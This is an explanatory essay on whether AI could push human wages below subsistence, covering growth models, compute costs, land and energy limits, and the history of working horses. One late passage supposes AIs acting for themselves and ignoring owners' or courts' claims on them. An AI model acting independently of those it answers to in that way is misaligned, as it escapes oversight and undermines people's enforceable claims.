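The exponents in Hanson's formula add up to 0.77, so doubling the workers, computers and other capital together raises output by only 71 per cent. He chose diminishing returns to keep his growth estimates conservative, but they also affect wages, because each doubling cuts the output that one more worker adds by about 15 per cent, even when factories multiply as fast as machine workers. Returns diminish in this way when production also needs something that doesn't double.

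### Korinek and Suh's race

In Hanson's model, wages fall as computers get cheaper. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can collapse because machines become able to do more, even if they get no cheaper.

The two economists break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks steadily higher in the ranking. People and machines do tasks below the current limit equally well, but only people can do the tasks above it. The economy needs every kind of task, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

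For an economy with ten machines per worker and tasks that depend strongly on one another, their formula gives these results, with output and the wage both starting at 1:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

As automation begins, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Human work is the bottleneck, so its value climbs. But the same number of workers then has to fit into fewer and fewer tasks. At some point people are as plentiful in their remaining tasks as machines are in theirs, and an employer gains no more from another worker than from another machine. The two then earn the same. This happens when the share of tasks automated reaches

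*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is now the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. With ten machines per worker, that share is ten-elevenths, or 91 per cent. The wage has by then lost about 85 per cent of its peak value, even though no machine can do the last 9 per cent of tasks.

With 100 machines per worker, the same point would come at 99 per cent. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from people compared with how fast investment gives them more machines to work alongside.

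How the race ends depends partly on how hard human work can get. The brain has finite computing power, so there may be a most difficult task that any human can do. Once machines reach it, they can do everything, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. But if there is always a long tail of harder tasks, machines might take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year without ever finishing. Wages then keep growing if that fraction is smaller than the long-run growth rate of the machine stock, which is

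(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*

Here *A* is what one machine produces in a year, as a fraction of its price. *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year, and *η* measures how reluctant people are to consume less now so they can consume more later. Korinek and Suh's sample values are *A* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.04, *δ* = 0.1 and *η* = 2, which put the dividing line at 18 per cent a year. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year. Wages grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, when machines take over 9 per cent. If machines take over more than 18 per cent, the tasks left to people shrink faster than the number of machines grows, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

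In their simulations with these values, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around year nine, after investment has caught up.

In an update to his essay, Smith takes this model to mean that people remain highly complementary to machines until the very end, so that the difference between good and bad results "depends on an edge case". That understates the danger, because the wage in the table collapses while people still have tasks that no machine can do, and with an endless tail of tasks the outcome depends on the speed of automation. But Smith is right that the wage does not go to zero. It returns to 1, its level before any automation. Restrepo reached the same lower limit by imagining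 workers who withdrew to a zone without AI.

The limit disappears when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that production needs and investment cannot increase. They assume its owners receive a tenth of all income. As investors add machines, each machine has less of the resource to work with, so the return falls. Investors stop when the return, at 14 per cent of a machine's price a year, just makes up for wear and for having to wait for their money. A worker can do exactly what one machine does, so the wage falls to the same level. With one unit each of labour and the fixed resource, the wage would be 0.45 without automation. With automation it ends at 0.14, by which time there are nearly 118,000 machines per worker.

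An endless supply of human tasks does not prevent this. In their simulation, machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages would grow for ever at that pace without the fixed resource, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine.

### Smith's reply about abundance

Critics of Smith's original essay often objected that he had not understood how cheap compute would get. He replied in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI. This raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything but its most productive work, and he expects that cost to rise without limit as AI produces more.

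He is right that the opportunity cost doesn't fall to zero just because AI is plentiful. But it depends on what one more AI-hour would produce, which need not rise with total output. In the earlier example, 1,000 AIs produced 66,667 inspected reports an hour, or about 67 each. A million would produce 66.7 million, which is still about 67 each. A human's hour is worth a tenth of an AI-hour in either economy, or about 6.7 inspected reports, so the human's pay stays the same even though society is a thousand times richer.

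The opportunity cost would rise if AI became better at its most productive work, but the human would benefit only if AI improved less at the work she sells.

Strong demand can also raise the price of an AI-hour while supply is short, which may be happening now. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The research group Epoch AI, which published the analysis, expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. While the shortage lasts, Smith's mechanism protects some human jobs, but high prices also reward building more capacity.

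Smith thinks that building compute will stay difficult. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence of bottlenecks that affect compute but not people. But computing can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Under Moore's law, chip performance doubles about every two years, so it quadruples in the time a factory's cost doubles. If the factory made the same number of chips, the cost of computing power would halve. Korinek and Suh treat chip factories as a short-term bottleneck, since investors can build more of them. In their model, compute for newly automated tasks earns very high returns at first, and further investment then brings them down to the return on other capital. Wages fall while the new compute is replacing workers, then recover once the displaced workers have moved to other tasks, provided there are enough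 of those tasks.

### What the copies crowd

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what else is scarce. Suppose the human inspector rents a room whose price depends mostly on land, and consider her again before and after builders catch up with demand.

| | AI-hour rents for $20 | AI-hour rents for $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | 20 cents | 2 cents |
| Most her hour can earn | $2 | 20 cents |
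| Reports her hour buys | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of work to pay for a $10 room | 5 | 50 |

A worker who bought only things like reports could take a 90 per cent cut in dollar pay and still buy as much as before, because their prices would fall just as much. This holds in Restrepo's model, where compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. More AI copies shrink labour's share of income there but do not lower the real wage. The real wage can still fall when AI takes over a human bottleneck, but further copies after that do not lower it again.

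In such an economy, investors always find another machine worth building. In Korinek and Suh's example, a machine returns 50 per cent of its price a year, however many machines there are. Machine rents still equal costs, but only because the interest that investors demand has risen to match that return. If the model includes land or minerals, machine rents fall instead, and wages fall with them.

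Paying for the room takes ten times as many hours of work because nobody can copy the land under it, and it will take even more if AI's owners bid up the land's price.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a similar squeeze before the Industrial Revolution. Land was fixed and the population grew, so each additional worker added less to the harvest, and pay fell to what a person needed to survive. Then machines and technology improved much faster than the number of workers grew, and labour became the bottleneck. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it. AI that can do any human job would add workers far faster than births ever did. If land or energy ran short, these workers would push down human wages as population growth once did.

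Faster invention could counteract the crowding. Korinek and Suh find that automating research can raise economy-wide productivity fast enough to lift wages even after machines can do everything. They think fixed resources will probably eventually hold back both production and research, but they don't model the two effects together.

### How fast capacity is growing and what it costs

The number of AI workers that could be run is already growing much faster than any human workforce. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even at the slower rate, the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

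Growth in computing power understates the growth in AI workers. Running agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, also depends on chips' memory and how quickly chips exchange data. Li took these into account in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) and estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

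*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 to 2027. Running today's most capable models around the clock, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of eight billion full-time workers. These figures don't account for the quality of the work, and delays in building data centers could leave some of the chips idle.

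Li and Bye's revenue estimates also imply a rough price for hiring such a worker. At the prices AI companies currently charge software developers, a fifth of this compute would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Scaling that revenue up to all of the compute and dividing by the agents' working hours gives between $9 and $90 an hour for a top model. The range is wide because the revenue and hours estimates are both uncertain. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with supply. A glut would hurt AI companies and lower the most that employers would pay people for the same work.

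The cost of supplying compute is easier to estimate. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon and Anthropic's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The data center has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so each H100's worth costs $50,000, or $1.14 an hour over five years of constant use. Electricity adds about 13 cents an hour if it costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and interest, staff and repairs add more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, so investors can expect customers for more such data centers.

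Newer hardware and more efficient models keep reducing the cost of an AI's work. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest system produced AI output for agents at a thirty-fifth of the previous system's cost in the company's own tests. As the seller, Nvidia has reason to choose flattering tests, but the wider trend is also steep. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

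The price of a fixed level of AI performance is the closest available measure of *α* × *c*, the most an employer would pay a person for work that AI can do. It is imperfect because performance is measured with standard tests, and most jobs involve more than those tests cover. If the compute to replace an hour of a person's work costs $50 today, a ninefold fall would bring it below $6 within a year.

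## Comparing the wage with the cost of keeping a human alive

Whether anyone could live on $6 an hour depends on what food, shelter and energy cost at the time. Ricardo's theorem doesn't tie wages to those costs. An employer pays no more than it would cost to get the work done another way, and a worker's hunger doesn't raise that limit. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone else.

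### The inspector's food

In the example of reports and inspections, an hour of human work saves a tenth of an AI-hour. An eight-hour day earns the inspector 0.8 AI-hours, which is worth 80 reports. Suppose the land and energy that feed her for a day could instead run an AI for 0.2 hours. An AI's owner would pay up to 20 reports for that land and energy. She can match that and have 60 reports left.

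Now let the AI become ten times as productive at both tasks.

| | At the start | AI ten times better at both |
|---|---|---|
| A day's pay | 80 reports | 80 reports |
| The same pay in AI-hours | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| AI-hours that the land and energy for her food could run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What those AI-hours produce | 20 reports | 200 reports |
| Left after she matches the AI owner's bid | 60 reports | 120 too few |

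Her work is as good as before, and employers still profit from hiring her. She also earns ten times what she could by writing reports herself. But the AI's owner can now offer 200 reports for the land and energy needed to produce her meals, while she has only 80 to offer.

She can live on her wages only if

*h* × *α* > *s*

where *h* is the number of hours she works in a day, *α* is the replication cost of each hour, and *s* is the number of AI-hours that her day's land and energy could run. A more productive AI lowers *α*. An AI that needs less energy raises *s*, because the same field or power line then supports more of it. Both make the condition harder to meet.

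Better farming lowers *s*. If AI also learned to grow her food with a tenth of the land and energy, *s* would drop to 0.02, her food would cost 20 reports again, and she would be as well off as at the start. Lower prices from AI, a common reply to worries about wages, help someone close to subsistence only if the things she needs to stay alive get cheaper about as fast as AI gets better at her job.

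The example overstates how much AI's owners can bid for land and energy, because it gives them no other expenses. If part of what an AI-hour earns goes on chips and buildings, the owners can't bid the full 200 reports. They outbid the inspector only if more than 40 per cent is left over. In the figures for the New Carlisle data center, electricity came to about a tenth of the combined cost of equipment and power. If owners spent only that share on land and energy, they would bid 20 reports, and the inspector could still buy food. The share can grow, though. Investors can keep building chips, which pushes the price of chips down towards the cost of making them, but they can't make more land. As chips get cheaper, more of what an AI-hour earns goes to landowners.

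### Half an acre of crops or of solar panels

Real quantities allow a rough version of the same comparison. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person. American solar farms produce about 40 kilowatts per acre, averaged over nights and seasons, so half an acre of panels would supply about 20 kilowatts. The electricity cost at New Carlisle implies that each H100 chip's worth of computing uses about 1.6 kilowatts. The land that feeds one person could therefore power the equivalent of about 12 H100s around the clock, or 300 chip-hours a day.

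An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 chips, so replacing an eight-hour day of human work would take 80 to 8,000 chip-hours. The worker saves more than the 300 chip-hours her land could power unless the true figure is near the bottom of that range. If AI came to need a tenth as much computing for the same work, the range would be 8 to 800, and she would save less than her land could power over much of it. These figures could be off by a factor of several, and the brain estimate by much more, because many tasks take far less computing than a brain has.

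The calculation also wrongly treats solar panels and chips as free, and today's land prices show how much difference that makes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that the median American house costs as much as over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If the house costs $400,000, that is about $1,000 an acre. Even at ten times that price, the half acre that feeds a person would cost $5,000, or about 70 cents a day at 5 per cent interest.

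The electricity from half an acre of panels sells for about $38 a day at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Most of that now pays for the panels and their installation. If panels became almost free and the price of electricity stayed the same, competition could push the rent of the half acre towards $38 a day. Someone on $6 an hour would earn $48 in an eight-hour day and have $10 left after rent for seed, machinery, transport and a home.

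That is a long way off, partly because panels and data centers don't need farmland. They can go in deserts, on roofs, and perhaps eventually at sea. Developers will compete hard for farmland only when they have used up the cheaper sites, or when it is close to something else they need, such as a power line.

Energy could become scarce sooner. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith concedes that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford it. He gives two precedents in which richer people elsewhere outbid locals for local resources. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, land went to cash crops for distant buyers, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

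Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, by taxing AI's owners or limiting the resources AI can use. That seems likely in a democracy where the hungry can vote. His Indian example is less comforting because India had a working government and courts throughout the famine, though that government answered to London.

### Barnett's argument

The examples so far assume that AI workers multiply until land and energy run short. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, used a standard model of growth to explain why they might. He wrote it for Epoch AI's newsletter, and by AGI he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. Output is

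*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 or less. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The wage is labour's marginal product, which here is the derivative of output with respect to *L*:

*W* = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so more workers lower the wage. More capital or better technology raises it. AI that can do any job counts as labour, so building a million AI workers affects the wage the same way as a million more people looking for work.

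Barnett worries that in the short run, AI workers could multiply much faster than everything they work with. Doubling the American railway network would take many years of planning and permits, while the supply of computing power doubles quickly. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, and AI makes the workforce 100 times as large while capital stays the same. The wage then falls by 84 per cent. If capital grows tenfold in the meantime, the wage falls by 60 per cent, and if capital also grows 100-fold, the wage doesn't fall.

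Barnett warns that this version of the argument could mislead, because the same AI workers would help build factories and do research, which would raise *K* and *A* too. The fall might then last only until construction catches up, but even a few years could ruin someone without savings.

His long-run argument adds land, written here as *N*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *N*^*c*

The three exponents now add up to 1, so doubling workers, capital and land would double output. But because land is fixed, doubling only workers and capital less than doubles output, and the wage falls even if capital grows as fast as the number of AI workers.

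How far the wage falls depends on *c*. If *c* is 0.1, a 100-fold increase in both workers and capital lowers the wage by 37 per cent, and a millionfold increase lowers it by 75 per cent. Each doubling lowers it by about 7 per cent, which a 7 per cent improvement in technology would offset. On these numbers, land looks like a weak constraint, and better technology could offset its effect for a long time.

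The wage buys much less land, however. In this model an acre's rent is *c* × *Y* / *N*, so the amount of land that an hour's pay can rent is

*W* / rent = (*a* / *c*) × (*N* / *L*)

Technology cancels out of the formula because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. With 100 times as many workers, an hour's wage rents a hundredth as much land, however advanced the technology. For workers who need land, better technology offers protection only if it gets more food or housing out of each acre.

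Korinek also points out, in response to the popular prediction that AI will make all prices fall, that what people can afford depends on relative prices, which can't all fall at once. If computers, robots and human work become cheaper compared with housing, energy and food, then anyone who lives by working can afford less of them. He adds that high land prices have encouraged land-saving inventions, such as skyscrapers, and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth.

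Barnett agrees that invention could keep wages up for many years after AGI. Invention has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and AI researchers could speed it up. He is pessimistic because he thinks invention must end. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages towards the minimum needed to keep a worker going.

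When all workers are human, subsistence sets a floor on wages. If pay falls below it, people die or have fewer children, labour becomes scarcer, and pay recovers. AI removes this floor. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI could do the same work on 10, competition could push pay down to the cost of those 10 watts, and AI's owners would keep adding AI workers while people went hungry. Barnett thinks AI could do more work per unit of energy even on hardware no better than the brain, since people get tired and did not evolve for modern jobs. Present hardware uses far more than 10 watts. An H100 with its share of the data center uses about 16 times as much power as a human body, though this comparison leaves out the energy needed to grow, move and cook food, which is several times the energy the food contains.

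Barnett puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are his own guesses, since the model contains no dates. They take into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer humans, and a period when people won't trust AI to manage or govern. The argument about the limits of invention barely supports the 100-year figure, because productivity that grew by 1 per cent a year would not triple in a century. A crash that soon would require either that AI use up most of the useful inventions very quickly or that the number of AI workers grow much faster than technology can save land.

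### When more AI workers raise pay

Barnett's model treats an AI worker and a human as perfect substitutes. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell shows how much depends on that. Full automation raises total output and lowers the share that goes to labour, and the wage can move either way. One of his examples is

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))²

where *AK* is the stock of machines and *BL* the amount of human labour, both adjusted for how productive they are. Machines can produce everything without people here, but people still make them slightly more useful. Set *B* and *L* to 1. If *AK* grows from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 2 to 11, even though labour's share of output drops from a half to 9 per cent.

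Trammell finds that if capital is all of one kind and technology for people does not change, wages reliably fall only when two conditions both hold. The economy as a whole must have diminishing returns, which scarce land would cause, and machines must be close enough to perfect substitutes for people. He thinks scarce resources currently have a weak effect, because their owners receive only a small share of output. Barnett commented that these were almost exactly his conditions, so the two disagree mainly about how likely the conditions are to hold, and when.

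*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how close a substitute AI has to be to lower human pay when the number of factories doesn't keep up with the number of AI workers. Let *r* measure how easily AI workers replace human ones, with 1 meaning perfectly, and let *b* again be the exponent on capital. Once AI workers do nearly all the work, adding more of them raises human pay if *r* is below 1 − *b* and lowers it if *r* is above 1 − *b*.

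With *b* at 0.4, the dividing line for *r* is 0.6. A 100-fold increase in AI workers then raises human pay by 58 per cent if *r* is 0.5, and cuts it by 75 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, the cut is 84 per cent, as in Barnett's short-run case. Small differences between what people and AI can do, or between what customers will accept from each, could therefore determine whether wages rise or fall. This is little comfort, because AI developers are working to remove those differences.

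Trammell also disputes a calculation by Korinek and Suh in which wages settle at a low level once machines can fully replace people. He argues that this level comes from an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's economy to one where machines can do everything, and says Korinek agreed when they discussed it. An equally reasonable choice could put the wage almost anywhere. In another of his models, the less capital it takes to build a robot that equals one worker, the lower the wage.

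### Priced out of the market for tools

Restrepo argued that AI could not lower total wages, because workers could always leave and produce what they produced before AI. But to do that, they would need to take their tools with them or rent new ones at a price they could afford.

A carpenter who borrows $50,000 for a workshop might make furniture worth $50,000 a year in it, but only $1,000 worth with his bare hands. At 5 per cent interest, ignoring wear and tear, the workshop costs him $2,500 a year and he keeps $47,500. If investors can earn 50 per cent a year from factories run by AI, nobody will lend to him for less, so the workshop costs him $25,000 and he keeps $25,000. At 98 per cent he keeps $1,000, the same as he could make with his bare hands. At any higher rate he would earn more without the workshop.

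Building more workshops doesn't solve this, however easy they may be to build, because the money for each one could have gone into an AI factory instead. The carpenter has to match what that factory would have earned. His wage can therefore collapse even if land isn't scarce and the economy's total stock of equipment is growing faster than ever.

Trammell has a formal version in which some capital produces goods by itself and some only helps people work:

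*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)^*b* × (*BL*)^(1 − *b*)

Here *z* is the fraction of capital that people use, *A* is how productive capital is without them, and *B* is how productive people are. Investors divide the capital so that it earns the same return in both uses. Suppose *b* is one third and *A* increases 100-fold while *B* stays the same. Capital per worker then falls by a factor of 1,000 and the wage by a factor of ten, no matter how large *K* becomes. In the carpenter's case, the wage would not fall below what the carpenter could earn without tools.

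Technology that helps people work could keep wages from falling. In this example, wages hold steady if *B* grows at half the rate of *A* and rise if it grows faster. AI could well design excellent tools for people to use, but investors would have to find them worth developing when the same effort could go into machines that need no operator.

*Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that a farmer without land, a tractor or seeds produces very little, and that AI could come to use all three better than the best farmer. People would be left with work that takes a lot of labour and almost no equipment, which the essay calls "a very slim set of jobs." Even a singer who needs no equipment needs an audience's time, and an AI can compete for that time by offering each listener something made for them.

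People who already own their land and tools are in a much better position than those who have to rent. The Amish, who keep most modern technology out of their communities and own a lot of farmland, could keep living as they do however productive AI became outside. They would get enormous offers for their land, but they wouldn't have to accept them. A tax on the market value of land might force them to sell, since the tax would rise with the offers. Only people who own enough land to feed themselves have this option.

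### Living on rent, dividends or transfers

If the carpenter owns his workshop outright, the same change makes him rich. When AI factories earn 150 per cent a year, he can stop making furniture and rent out his $50,000 workshop for $75,000 a year. His income is then higher than ever, even though his work is worth almost nothing.

Restrepo uses this to defend part of his result. He argues that even when land and other resources are scarce, people's combined income from wages and from owning those resources would be higher with AGI than without it, not counting income from compute. In the previous section's economy with a fixed resource, the wage fell from 0.45 to 0.14. By the same formulas, the rent on that resource rises from 0.05 per worker to about 1,830. Someone who owned a ten-thousandth of an average holding would receive 0.18 a year in rent, more than the wage. Making up every worker's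 loss would take less than 0.02 per cent of the rents. The model has only one good, so it can't show food becoming more expensive relative to other things, but the rents exceed the lost wages by a very wide margin.

AI's output could still have buyers if nobody earned a living wage. The money from everything the economy sells is income to somebody. Whatever doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of land, chips and companies, who can spend it on themselves or on building more capacity.

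For most people the outcome depends on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell reports that about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. He doubts that property would protect them, because most of the value of a cheap house comes from the building or from being close to other people, and robot factories need neither. Land itself might become valuable later if solar panels and factories start to fill the world.

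Wealth would also become more concentrated. The rich tend to save more and can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. In the past, accumulating capital made labour relatively scarce and raised wages, which limited inequality. Trammell expects this to stop when capital can do the work itself. He thinks that without high taxes on capital across the world, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at that point and saved the most, or to their heirs. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with cheap labour.

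People who own nothing would have to rely on transfers, which look affordable. Korinek suggests giving workers a "small sliver" of the extra output. Feeding everyone in the world for $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 7 to 8 per cent of what the world now produces. If the economy grew by 18 per cent a year for 20 years, as in one of the scenarios he describes, the same amount would be about 0.3 per cent of output. But if food prices rose as fast as the economy, the share would not shrink.

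It is less certain that anyone would pay to keep humans alive than that they could. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, the standard answer to mass unemployment, but warns that those in power would have less incentive to care about people. A government funded by taxes on data centers would not need its citizens healthy and at work, as one funded by taxes on wages does. Trammell thinks redistribution might grow instead, because one of the main arguments against taxing productive people more is that it can discourage them from working, and this would not apply to robots.

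Governments also tend to limit transfers to their own residents. The United States could feed its population by taxing the AI companies based there, but a poor country without AI companies or valuable minerals would have little to tax and would depend on foreign aid.

Barnett expects people to live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity even if wages crash, and he says his odds are about wages, not well-being. He adds that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that they could then no longer fall back on their wages.

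Each of these incomes depends on somebody enforcing a claim. A shareholder needs courts that will make a company pay its dividends, and a pensioner needs a government that can collect taxes from whoever controls the AI. If AIs act for themselves, shares in AI companies may be worth very little, and a landlord could collect rent only if the AI tenants chose to pay or somebody could evict them.

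## Checking the reasoning against what happened to working horses

For thousands of years, people kept horses because a horse's work was worth more than its food and shelter. In the first half of the twentieth century, engines made that work worth less than the horse's upkeep, and most working horses disappeared. Their history is a test of whether a comparative advantage is enough to keep anyone fed.

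### Horses survived canals and railways

Early industrial technology was good for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the case can teach about AI, begins with canals. A horse can tow about 50 times as much weight in a boat as it can pull in a cart, so when England began building many canals around 1750, some people expected to need far fewer horses. But cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, and overall demand for horses held steady or grew.

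Railways replaced horses on some routes. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service predicted the "annihilation" of the trade, and the prediction was roughly right where coaches competed directly with trains. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one was left. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and according to the historian Matthew Lowenstein, the railway companies also needed horses to move wagons where there was no line. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

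The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The British agricultural census figures in Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* are lower, probably because they miss most horses in towns, but they also rise until 1901. Farms in Great Britain had about 940,000 horses for agricultural work in 1871 and 1.09 million in 1901.

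Anyone who predicted in 1900 that machines would make horses useless would have had 150 years of evidence against them. Optimists about human work make a similar argument when they point out that people have always found new jobs after automation.

### Tractors on American farms

The internal combustion engine could do nearly everything a horse did. Clark's total for working horses in England had dropped below two million by 1924. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) used farm censuses and government surveys to trace the change from horses to engines in the United States between 1910 and 1960.

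Accounts of the American decline put the peak anywhere from about 1910 to the early 1920s, mostly because they count different animals. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 if foals are included, or at 20.7 million in 1923 if only animals aged three or over are counted. Including horses kept off farms moves the peak earlier, because their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925. Leaving out mules probably does the same, since more and more farms were buying them in the 1910s. By 1960 fewer than three million horses and mules remained on farms, a drop of at least 85 per cent from the 1923 peak and 88 per cent from the 1918 one, in line with the usually cited figure of 85 per cent.

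| | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

The change took decades partly because early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops or power the equipment they towed. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could do both, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. Until then, most farmers who bought a tractor kept their horses. In 1940, 19 per cent of farms had both horses and tractors, and fewer than 5 per cent had only tractors. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

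Horses also got cheaper, which kept them competitive for longer. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Even in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, where only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, horse prices had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Some Californian tractor dealers took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. Wages could likewise fall in places that use little AI if people displaced by AI elsewhere compete for the same work.

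Breeders anticipated the decline long before the horses were gone. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q" after Tobin's q, a similar measure for company assets. When the ratio fell by 10 per cent and stayed there, breeding fell by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s, six important states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. Horses and mules still supplied 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms at the time, but most investment in new power was already going to tractors.

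The population therefore shrank mainly because old horses died and few foals replaced them. The average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Of the 314,000 that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 per cent. That share rose after the war but never reached half. Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept their old animals because they were fond of them.

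### The horse's advantage at ploughing

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. The horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

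Suppose a farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare capacity for hauling.

| | Tractor alone | Tractor and horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse ploughs | – | 1 acre |
| Tractor ploughs | 3 acres in 0.6 of a day | 2 acres in 0.4 of a day |
| Tractor hauls | 20 ton-miles in 0.4 of a day | 30 ton-miles in 0.6 of a day |

The horse adds ten ton-miles, twice what it could haul by itself. The tractor would need a fifth of a day to do the horse's work (its replication cost, in the terms of the earlier inspection example), and it can haul ten ton-miles in that time. Ricardo's arithmetic therefore still works when the less productive partner is a horse instead of England.

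But the horse has to eat. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day. If keeping it costs $1.20 a day, the farmer saves 20 cents a day by getting rid of it, even though its comparative advantage is in hauling. Clark made the same point about England's real horses. Some wage would always have kept them all in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

Commenters on the essay asked why cheaper feed didn't solve the problem. Tractors made farming more productive and left fewer horses to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. The essay's author suggested in reply that the other costs of keeping a horse mattered more. This can be checked against records from Illinois farms, in which Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein (*The Horse and the Tractor*, 1921) found that feed made up 72 per cent of the cost of keeping a work horse between 1913 and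 1918. The rest went on care, shelter, harness, interest and smaller items such as shoeing.

If the horse in the example has the same mix of costs, halving the price of feed cuts its upkeep from $1.20 to 77 cents a day, so it is worth keeping again at 10 cents a ton-mile. But motor vehicles also make hauling cheaper. If the price of hauling falls to 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth only 50 cents a day and the farmer should still get rid of it. Below about 3 cents, it would not be worth keeping even with free feed, because its other costs are 34 cents a day.

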